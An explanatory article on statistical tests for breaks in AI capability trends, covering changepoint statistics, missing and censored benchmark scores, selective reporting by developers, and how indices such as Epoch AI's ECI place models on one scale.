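# Testing for a joint break in AI progress when models are released irregularly and many scores are missing

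## What do AI progress series look like, and what does a joint changepoint test do?

Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a developer releases a model, someone runs it on some benchmarks and adds the scores to a record that goes back several years. If scores climb at a steady rate and then start to climb faster, the record contains a changepoint, or break. A changepoint test is a statistical procedure for judging whether an apparent break is more than noise. A joint changepoint test combines evidence from several series to look for a break at a date they share.

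Statisticians developed these tests largely on data that arrive on a schedule, such as hourly wind speeds, monthly incident counts or the weekly number of faults in a telephone network. AI scores arrive irregularly, when companies release models, and only for the benchmarks that someone chose to run. Researchers are interested in breaks partly because progress may accelerate sharply if AI systems start to automate AI research, and a reliable test would detect the change.

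### The score table

The raw material is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This miniature has invented scores, in per cent:

| Release date | Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A | 84 | 61 | | |
| February 2024 | B | 87 | | 41 | |
| April 2024 | C | | 74 | 45 | |
| Early April 2025 | D | | | 80 | 12 |
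| Mid-April 2025 | E | | | 83 | 19 |

Half of the cells in this table hold a score, but real tables are much emptier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and 1,324 of the 6,802 cells hold a score. That is about 19%, or roughly seven benchmarks per model. This table excludes every model with three or fewer benchmarks, so the original table was even emptier.

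AI models are released at uneven intervals, and most benchmarks have no score on any given release date. Either problem could occur without the other. If a laboratory tested every model on every benchmark, it would have no missing scores, but its release dates could still be uneven. A monthly survey that rotated its questions would have evenly spaced dates but many missing answers.

Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come at uneven intervals. The ECI is a single capability scale that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from an incomplete table of scores, which now covers 41 benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's GPT-4 set a record in March 2023 that stood for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it. Three more records followed within three months. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after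 7 days, or after 16 using the release date in a later Epoch AI table. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus took the top spot, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

A series can be a single column of this table, ordered by release date, or an index such as the ECI, which combines each row into one number. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four series, including the ECI, a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

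### A break in one series

A changepoint is a date at which the level or slope of a series changes. In a jump, the series moves to a new level and continues from there. In a slope change, the level is the same just before and just after the break, but the rate of progress is different from then on.

The jump is the simpler case, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, build the standard test for it from the ground up. Take a complete, evenly spaced series of n readings. For each candidate date τ, compute the mean of the readings up to τ and the mean of those after it, then divide the gap between them by its standard error. The result is the CUSUM statistic:

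C(τ) = √(τ(n − τ)/n) × |mean before − mean after| / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The square root makes the statistic comparable across dates, because a mean of one or two readings is noisier than a mean of four. The test reports a break if the largest C(τ) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the readings are 10, 12, 11, 11, 14, 15, 13 and 14, with σ equal to 1.

| Break after reading | Mean before | Mean after | Difference | C(τ) |
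|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 12.86 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 11.00 | 13.00 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 13.40 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 14.00 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 11.60 | 14.00 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| 6 | 12.17 | 13.50 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 12.29 | 14.00 | 1.71 | 1.60 |

The statistic is largest, at 4.24, for a break after the fourth reading. The difference in means is almost as large for a break after the first reading, but the earlier mean is then based on only one reading, so the statistic is 2.67. If the date were fixed in advance, a threshold of 1.96 would give a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no break. Choosing the largest statistic from seven dates requires a higher threshold. Dividing the 5% equally among the dates gives a cautious threshold of 2.69, which 4.24 still exceeds.

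This test is the wrong tool for a series that is already rising. The readings 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 contain no break at all, yet the formula gives 5.66 at the midpoint, because the later half of any climb has a higher mean than the earlier half. AI capability series climb, so the useful test is usually the one for a slope change. It fits a line with one bend:

score at time t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

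The slope is b before τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c afterwards. For each candidate τ, the analyst fits this bent line by least squares and records how much it reduces the sum of squared errors compared with a straight line. The analyst then divides this reduction by σ² and uses the result in place of the squared CUSUM. The estimated break is the τ with the largest value. Epoch AI ran this search on 17 record-setting models, trying 5,000 candidate dates and leaving out the first and last tenth of the range.

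Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, advise against looking for changes in slope by taking the differences between successive readings. Differencing is a shortcut because it turns a change in slope into a change in mean, but it loses much of the information about where the change occurs. In their simulated example, changes in slope that are easy to see in the raw data almost disappear in the differences.

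Bends are also hard to detect early, because the old and new trends start from the same point and take time to separate. Consider the noiseless readings 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, in which the rate of progress doubles at the fourth. The squared errors around the best-fitting straight line total only 1.86. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the change in slope would be √1.86, or 1.36, standard errors, which would not pass even the lenient threshold of 1.96. With three more readings at each end, the same change would be 3.40 standard errors.

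### Several series at once

If a new training method lifts mathematics, coding and reasoning scores in the same month, testing each series separately loses power because it ignores the shared timing. *Efficient search methods for high dimensional time-series* (Bardwell, 2017) makes this point about separate tests in general. A joint test computes a statistic for every series at each candidate date, combines these into one number per date, and finds the date with the largest number.

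There are several ways to merge the statistics. *Changepoint Detection for Data Intensive Settings* (Tickle, 2019) compares adding up their squares with keeping only the largest. With ten independent series and one date fixed in advance, if every series has a modest statistic of 1.5, the largest is far below the threshold of about 2.8 for a maximum over ten series. But the squares add up to 22.5, above the 5% threshold of 18.3 for a sum of ten. If instead one series has a statistic of 3 and the other nine have 1, a typical value for pure noise, the maximum passes its threshold. The sum of squares is 18.0, just below its threshold, because noise from the other nine series dilutes the one real signal.

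So the sum suits a break that most series share, and the maximum suits a break confined to a few. An analyst who does not know which kind of break to expect can run both tests. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) does this and merges the two p-values into a single result.

The remaining option is a weighted combination, which keeps the signs, so changes in the same direction add up while noise partly cancels. With equal weights, ten independent series that all move up by 1.5 standard errors give a combined statistic of 1.5 × √10, or 4.74, against a threshold of 1.96. This is a much stronger result than the sum of squares gave. The best weights favour the series that change most, but nobody knows beforehand which those are, so a practical method has to estimate the weights. Testing an index such as the ECI is in effect a test of this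 kind, with the weighting done before the test.

Pooling series helps to date a break as well as detect it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that lengthening a single series does little to sharpen the estimated date of a jump, because most of the information about the date comes from the readings next to it. Additional series supply more readings there. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) shows formally that with many series that share a break, the estimate can converge to the break date itself, whereas a single series identifies only the break's relative position in the sample.

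These calculations assumed independent series, but benchmark scores are far from independent. A model that is unusually good for its release date tends to score well on everything, because its model-specific deviation, the distance of its ability from the trend at release, affects all of its scores. If every pair of series has a correlation of ρ, then d series carry as much information about a shared movement as d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten series carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and the earlier 4.74 falls to 2.02. Using all 38 benchmarks instead of ten raises the effective number only to 1.9, and adding more could not raise it above 2.

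The true correlation is probably high. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of essentially the same data in which two underlying components account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. According to the econometric survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), when strong common factors drive all the series, adding more series no longer makes the estimated break date converge faster, and the problem reduces to the single-series case.

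### False alarms, power and delay

Three quantities describe how well a test works. The false-alarm rate is the probability of reporting a break when there is none. Power is the probability of reporting a break of a given size when there is one. Detection delay is the time between the break and the first report of it. Raising the threshold for reporting a break lowers the false-alarm rate but also reduces power and lengthens the delay, so each quantity is hard to interpret without the other two.

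The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per test or per year. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on twelve independent batches of data in a year, has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Repeated tests on a growing record share most of their data, so the yearly chance would be lower than 46% but still above 5%.

For a jump of size Δ, power depends mainly on n·q(1 − q)·Δ²/σ², where q is the fraction of readings before the break. Halving the jump therefore quadruples the number of readings needed. A break with only a tenth of the data after it needs nearly three times as many readings as one in the middle, so recent changes in the pace of progress are harder to detect. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a mid-series jump of half a standard deviation and found that the test had power of around 50% with 100 readings and more than 97% with 400. Low power also leads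 to overestimates, because the breaks the test detects are the ones that noise has enlarged. With 100 readings, the estimated jump was 62% too big on average.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to measure detection delay and the false alarm rate for AI data. They fitted a bent line to artificial capability scores and declared an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. Under moderate noise, this rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, provided that all models accelerated. On artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54%. The short delay may partly reflect how readily the rule raises alarms. Unlike a CUSUM, a ratio of slopes doesn't account for how precisely the data determine each slope, so noise alone can push it above the threshold. They call the method fairly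 ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate.

### What the textbook test takes for granted

The basic test assumes equally spaced readings, noise of constant size, independent errors and complete data. AI series violate all four assumptions, though some violations are easier to correct for than others.

Uneven spacing is the least serious problem for a single series, because a bent-line fit can use the actual release dates. Fearnhead and Grose extended their software to do this when the other methods for slope changes still assumed evenly spaced data. The extension also handles noise of varying size by weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance. This would matter a good deal on the ECI, where Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 with a confidence range about 18 points wide, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3 with a range about 4 points wide. If those widths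 reflect the noise, o1 should get roughly twenty times as much weight as GPT-4, but an ordinary least-squares fit weights them equally.

Dependence between errors is a more serious problem, because it makes chance runs of high or low readings look like breaks. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of a long average is about three times the value given by the textbook formula for independent errors, and the CUSUM threshold should be about 1.7 times as high. AI series have several sources of dependence. For example, successive models from one developer share data and methods, and in a series of only record-holders, each reading must exceed the one before.

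The assumption of complete data fails most badly. Summing the statistics of 38 benchmarks at a candidate date requires each benchmark to have scores from before and after that date, from models that are comparable across benchmarks. In a table with 81% of its cells empty, a benchmark introduced in 2025 may have no scores from before the supposed break, and the means before and after a date can differ merely because different models have scores on different benchmarks.

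## Why are scores missing, and when does the pattern imitate a break?

Missing scores can imitate a break when the gaps depend on the date or on the scores themselves, as most gaps in AI score tables do. If an evaluator instead tossed a coin to decide whether to fill each cell, the gaps would make all estimates noisier but would not favour one date over another.

### How cells come to be empty

Many benchmarks are newer than the models. Of the 39 benchmarks whose release dates Ho and colleagues list, 22 appeared in 2024 or 2025, so a model from 2023 has no score on them unless someone tested it later. Some older models are tested later, as a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shows. It includes a GPT-4 score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions published eight months after GPT-4.

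Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once they are saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In Krakauer's table, models released after 2024 often lack scores on three older question sets, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande. Epoch AI reinforces this pattern by prioritizing unsaturated benchmarks in its collection, which supplied the data for Ho and colleagues.

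Evaluators also choose which models to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public frontier models, but says it should not be treated as a complete record even of those. One reason is that testing takes a lot of work. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and staff check suspicious successes by hand. Because its capacity is limited, METR skips some releases entirely. Epoch AI saves effort by running only benchmarks that are easy to run.

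The work also takes METR at least one to two weeks per model. METR published a result for OpenAI's o3 on the day of its release in April 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and had no result until February 2026. The page, whose latest listed update is from 8 May 2026, names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

Finally, developers decide which of their own results to publish. Ho and colleagues searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight developers and found that for 15 of 41 benchmarks, no developer had ever published a result.

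### Results known only as a bound

Some cells look empty or hold an unreliable number even though the evaluator has partial information about the score. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. An analyst can safely record a result above that limit as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call this a censored observation, which needs different treatment from a missing one.

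Two obvious ways of handling time horizons above the measurement limit distort a break test. Suppose the limit is 16 hours and the true time horizons of four successive models are 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. Recording the last two as 16 gives 8, 16, 16 and 16, which looks as if progress had stopped. Deleting them removes the evidence that it continued.

In the correct likelihood, an ordinary reading contributes the probability density at the observed value, and a censored one contributes the probability that the reading would be 16 hours or more. If the noise has a standard deviation of one doubling, that probability is 16% under a trend that predicts 8 hours for this model, 84% under one that predicts 32 hours, and 98% under one that predicts 64 hours. The censored reading therefore counts heavily against slow trends but hardly distinguishes between fast ones.

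The ceiling affects results below 16 hours too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound is a little under half of it, because the suite has few tasks long enough to measure how much further the model could go. Estimates in this range also depend more on the analysis. A technical note by METR (2026) describes a correction that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Such a correction changes the slope at the end of the series, where a test for a recent break gets its evidence.

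The 16-hour limit is specific to one set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that take humans far longer. Retesting a model on longer tasks can replace a bound with an estimate.

### Rubin's three cases

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what the probability of a gap depends on.

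Scores are missing completely at random if the probability that a score is missing does not depend on any score, observed or unobserved. An evaluator who chooses which benchmarks to run at random produces gaps like this. Ho and colleagues also produced them in the artificial data for their detection experiments, by assigning each model a random quarter of the benchmarks.

Scores are missing at random if the probability that a score is missing depends only on data the analyst has. Suppose an evaluator runs an expensive mathematics benchmark only on models that scored above 60% on a cheap one, and the cheap benchmark's scores are in the table. The missing scores meet this definition because the recorded scores fully explain them, even though they aren't random in the everyday sense. Scores missing because a benchmark did not exist yet are also missing at random, as long as the statistical model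 includes the release date.

Scores are missing not at random if the probability that a score is missing depends on its value, even after the analyst has accounted for all the recorded data. The standard AI example is a developer who runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement. Ho and colleagues simulated a version of this by deleting scores below 5% or above 95% from their artificial data.

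An evaluator's preference for frontier models could fall into either of the last two cases. Scores are missing at random if the evaluator picks models by their published scores, but probably not if the choice rests on private trials whose results never reach the table.

The distinction matters because it determines whether a likelihood may ignore the reason for the gaps. If scores are missing at random, the likelihood of everything the analyst sees splits in two:

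p(observed scores, pattern) = p(pattern | observed scores) × p(observed scores | trend)

The first factor does not involve the trend, so the analyst can drop it and estimate the trend from the second factor alone. This works only if the parameters governing the gaps are unrelated to those of the trend, and the statistical model includes whatever the gaps depend on, such as the cheap benchmark in the example above. If scores are missing not at random, the first factor depends on the unseen scores, so the analyst cannot drop it and needs an explicit statistical model of who leaves out which scores. The analyst cannot tell from the table which case applies, because the two differ only in the scores that nobody has.

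Even when an analyst can justify ignoring the pattern of missing scores, the justification applies only to estimating the trend. The false-alarm rate is how often the test would report a break across many repeated tables that contain none, so an analyst who sets the threshold by simulation still needs simulated tables with realistic gaps.

Selective reporting also has to change over time to imitate a break. Suppose scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points, and developers publish only the scores above the trend. Published scores are 3.2 points too high on average. If developers have always done this, the whole series is shifted up by that amount and contains no break. If they all start in the same month, the series jumps by 3.2 points that month. If the practice spreads gradually, the series temporarily rises faster.

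### Do developers report selectively?

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that developers report with those they do not. They counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of the eight developers had ever published a result on it. Because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, they used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. From these, they took the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with the most scores. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks. To put both estimates on one scale, they placed one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the calculation with different benchmarks as the shared one.

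Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. That is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark, and an average of 0.22.

This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a gap equal to a full year of progress, but weak evidence against a moderate one, such as a gap of six months. If the average p-value is two-sided and the random differences are roughly normal, the standard error is about 0.10 units and the 95% range is −0.07 to 0.31.

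The grouping also limits what the comparison can detect, because it treats a benchmark that one developer reported once the same as a benchmark that all eight always report. If a developer publishes only its good results on a popular benchmark, the comparison detects this only as far as it raises the average for the whole reported group. A positive difference would have been ambiguous anyway, because training a model specifically for popular benchmarks has the same effect as selective reporting.

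For a break test, the biggest limitation is that the 0.12 gap is an average over models from different dates. A constant gap would not bias the test, but a gap that grew from zero to 0.24 over a year could have the same average. In a series built only from reported benchmarks, that growth would raise the apparent pace from 0.55 to 0.79 units a year.

### When the mix of benchmarks changes

Missing scores that a likelihood-based analysis can ignore can still invalidate a simpler method. The most obvious way to summarize a model is to average whichever benchmark scores it has. In this invented example, evaluators introduce a hard third benchmark in July and do not test earlier models on it.

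| Release date | Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | P | 80 | 70 | | 75.0 |
| April | Q | 84 | 74 | | 79.0 |
| July | R | 88 | 78 | 8 | 58.0 |
| October | S | 92 | 82 | 14 | 62.7 |

The average falls by 21 points in July, although R beats Q on both benchmarks they share. The average over the first two benchmarks alone rises by exactly 4 points every quarter. The scores are missing at random because the release date explains every gap in the table, but a changepoint test on the last column would still find a large downward jump.

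Retiring a benchmark can have the opposite effect. For example, an old benchmark is stuck at 95 while a newer one gains 8 points per release, and evaluators drop the old one after the third model.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Average of available scores | Running total of average gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | 48 | 71.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 95 | 56 | 75.5 | 8 |
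| 4 | | 64 | 64.0 | 16 |
| 5 | | 72 | 72.0 | 24 |
| 6 | | 80 | 80.0 | 32 |

The average drops once and then climbs twice as fast as before. The last column adds up the average gains between successive models on the benchmarks they share. This removes the drop but is worse for a break test, because it leaves a clean doubling of the slope after the third model, the pattern that a test for accelerating progress is designed to detect. The models' progress on the new benchmark did not change at that point.

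One way to avoid both effects is to calculate every point from the same benchmarks. Anthropic seems to have done this for the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic as using 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 at earlier launches. It also notes that all the earlier values shifted slightly in the new plot, and infers that Anthropic recalculated every model's score on the smaller set. That would make the comparison consistent, but with fewer than half as many evaluations as before.

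### Keeping only the complete models

An outside analyst who wants a common set of benchmarks usually has to drop models as well. Complete-case analysis keeps only the models that have a score on every chosen benchmark. Every average then covers the same benchmarks, so a change in the mix cannot shift it, and any standard method will run on the remaining data.

Krakauer's table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models dating from February 2019 to December 2025, and 246 of its 546 cells contain scores. Requiring scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, and coding) leaves 22 models. Adding GPQA Diamond leaves 19, and adding a sixth benchmark leaves 9. Requiring all 14 would leave at most four, because only four models have a score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

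The 19 models are spread unevenly over the seven years, with 14 dating from between March 2023 and September 2024. Models from before 2023, such as GPT-2 and Google's PaLM, are excluded because they have no GPQA Diamond score. The full table has at least 13 models from the period that began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but at most four of them are among the 19. The highest-scoring of the 19 is o1-preview, which suggests that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the full table, are also missing.

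If whether a model dropped out depended only on its release date, a correctly specified trend fitted to the remaining models would be unbiased, but the test would have much less power. Power depends on n·q(1 − q), where n is the number of models and q is the share released after the break. For a jump in September 2024, this quantity is 3.2 with 19 models, four of them after the break. It would be 8.7 with all 39 models, 13 of them after the break, if every model were measured equally precisely.

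Release dates are only part of the explanation. A model from 2025 stays in the sample only if someone published its results on benchmarks that most developers had abandoned, so the models that remain may differ from others of their time. Krakauer combines the five scores into a single measure of general ability and finds that it rises faster from around mid-2024, shortly before reasoning models arrived. From September 2024 onwards, the evidence for that faster rise comes from at most four models.

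## How are models tested on different benchmarks put on one scale?

Requiring every model to have scores on the same five benchmarks removed about half the models from Krakauer's table. The standard alternative is to keep models with missing scores and estimate how hard each benchmark is, so that 40% on a hard test can count for more than 80% on an easy one. This method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

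### From scores to capabilities

Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = sigmoid(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

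Reversing the formula turns a score p into a capability C. The log odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal α(C − D). The difficulty D cancels out when two models are compared on the same benchmark, so the gap in their capabilities is the difference in their log odds divided by the slope α.

This makes it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark, if a third model links them. An early ECI table from Epoch AI includes these scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems:

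| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| o1 (medium effort) | | 73% |

Suppose the slopes are 0.15 for GSM8K and 0.25 for the AIME set, round values that roughly fit the table. On GSM8K, the log odds are 0.85 for Llama 2-70B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini, a difference of 1.47 after rounding, or 9.8 ECI points. On the AIME set, they are −2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 0.99 for o1, a difference of 3.58, or 14.3 points. So o1 is 24.1 points above Llama 2-70B. In Epoch AI's full fit, the gap is 24.0, although the close agreement is partly due to the choice of slopes.

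With a single link, the estimated gap can depend heavily on which model is used. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% and 1% on the same two benchmarks, and using it as the link gives a gap of 33.0 points. Most of the extra 9 points come from the 1% score. Near zero, small differences in score correspond to large differences in log odds, so raising that 1% to 2% would shrink the gap by 2.8 points. The full fit uses every score at once, so it doesn't depend on any one link and can also estimate the slopes.

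### Why the table must be connected

If no model had scores on both benchmarks, the table would split into two separate parts. An analyst could then add 10 points to every capability and difficulty in one part without changing any predicted score, so the data would contain no information about the gap between the parts. The software might still report a gap, but it would come from the fit's assumptions.

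A table can also be connected by very few scores. Anthropic computes its AECI from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the link between internal and external scores as sparse, because it relies on few shared evaluations and models. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI values directly with the public ECI.

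An error in such a link shifts every model on one side by the same amount. If four models join the two parts, and each gives an estimate of the gap with an independent error of 4 points, the average has a standard error of 2 points. More scores within either part would barely reduce that error.

The effect on a break test depends on where the weak link is. If it is between older and newer models, a 2-point error looks like a 2-point jump in capability at the date dividing them. The AECI's weak link is between internal and external benchmarks, so it mainly affects comparisons between Anthropic's models and those of other developers. The trend among Anthropic's own models should be affected much less, as long as they share many internal benchmarks.

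### Least squares and the Bayesian version

Ho and colleagues fit the curve by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. The fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores in the table. A 5-point miss counts the same on every benchmark, even though some benchmarks give much noisier results than others.

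Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian method in November 2026. One reason, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian fit produces a large set of plausible solutions, called posterior draws, each with a value for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

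The formula for the expected score μ stays the same. Actual scores scatter around it according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), with ν = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²)

This gives the score a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%.

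Scores near the maximum vary less, but they are also less informative about capability, because the curve is almost flat there. Dividing the standard deviation by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error, in ECI points, of a capability estimated from one score. With σ_b at 0.1 on both benchmarks, the errors are:

| Expected score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
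| 90% | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 25.1 | 9.6 |

The same is true of low scores. This is a good reason for Epoch AI's rule that a model can enter the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0 or 1.

The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.001 and 0.999. The cut-off matters because the likelihood depends on the log odds of the score, which are 6.9 at 0.999 but 9.2 at 0.9999. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice affects the index. Any such effect would be largest for models with many perfect scores, which tend to be the newest.

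### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The scores determine how models compare with one another, but the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit, which Celsius set by assigning values to the freezing and boiling points of water.

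Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They found that choosing a different benchmark changed the estimates very little. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If c stands for capability on the original, unscaled fit, then

ECI_m = 130 + 20 × (c_m − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet)

Epoch AI applies this formula to each posterior draw, so the two reference models always score exactly 130 and 150 and have no stated uncertainty. Their measurement errors appear instead in the values of all the other models.

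### Errors in the estimated capabilities

The ECI scores that an analyst tests for a break are estimates. Their errors differ in size, as those for GPT-4 and o1 do, and can be lopsided. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table of frontier models, the 90% interval for o1-mini extends 3.7 points below the estimate of 136.6 and 1.4 above it.

Recent models can be especially hard to place on the scale. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left few at the right level to measure it. The AECI's error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so the results vary less than they would across fresh sets of benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread would be half the usual standard error.

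The errors are also correlated, because models share benchmarks. Suppose the positions of five recent models depend mainly on one hard benchmark, and the fit overestimates its difficulty by 2 points. All five models will then be about 2 points too high. If the shared error and each model's own error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of the five has a standard error of 2.2. An analyst who assumed independent errors would calculate 1.3.

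Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit makes this kind of error, somewhat overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet. This would inflate the estimated capabilities of the first models to do well on them. Those models come at the end of the series, so the error could create an apparent acceleration.

The two fixed points add another shared error. Suppose the errors in the unscaled capabilities are independent, each with a standard deviation equivalent to 1 ECI point. After rescaling, a model at 140, midway between the reference models, has a standard error of 1.2 points. A model at 170 has a standard error of 2.4 points because the formula extrapolates well beyond GPT-5. The errors of two models at 170 have a correlation of 0.83, so the standard error of the difference between them is 1.4 points. Treating their intervals as independent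 would give 3.5. For one model at 110 and another at 170, the same assumption would also give 3.5, but the true figure is 4.5.

So the published intervals cannot be used as independent error bars in a bent-line fit. Weighting each model by the inverse of its variance would also give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 infinite weight. Running the break search on each posterior draw avoids both problems, because each draw is a complete and consistent set of capabilities. But the share of draws that show a break is not a false-alarm rate, because every draw comes from the same observed scores. Another solution is to estimate the scale and the time trend together in a state-space model.

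New data can also change the ECI of a model that nobody has tested again, because one fit covers all the data, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. In the early ECI table, o1-mini scores 136.8 and o3 scores 144.3, both at high effort, a gain of 7.4 points in seven months. In the September 2026 table the gain is 10.4 points, which makes the slope between the two models 40% steeper. Some of the change may come from the newer table listing one value per model instead of one per effort setting. A test repeated on each new version of the ECI therefore uses revised scores for older models as well as scores for added models.

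### Which results depend on the scale?

The result of a break test is often a ratio of slopes, such as a later pace twice the earlier one. Changing the scale's zero or unit affects neither this ratio nor the estimated date of the break. If the new scale is a + k × ECI, both slopes are k times as large, so their ratio stays the same.

A nonlinear change of scale can create or remove a break. Epoch AI estimated at the ECI's launch that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose the first model has a time horizon of 1 hour and the ECI then rises by 10 points a year. The time horizon rises to 4, 16 and 64 hours over the next three years, so the yearly gains are 3, 12 and 48 hours even though the gain in ECI points is the same each year.

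Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which the scores do not determine. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it did about as well as the sigmoid in cross-validation, accounting for 86.8% of the variation (R² = 0.868) compared with 86.4% (R² = 0.864).

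The two shapes can give different estimates of the pace of progress. Consider three models, released a year apart, that score 50%, 90% and 99% on one benchmark. The second year's gain is 9% larger than the first with the sigmoid, but less than a quarter of the first with the straight line. If the same models also have mid-range scores on harder benchmarks, the difference will be smaller. Rerunning a break test with a different curve would show how much of it remains.

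### Is one number enough?

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

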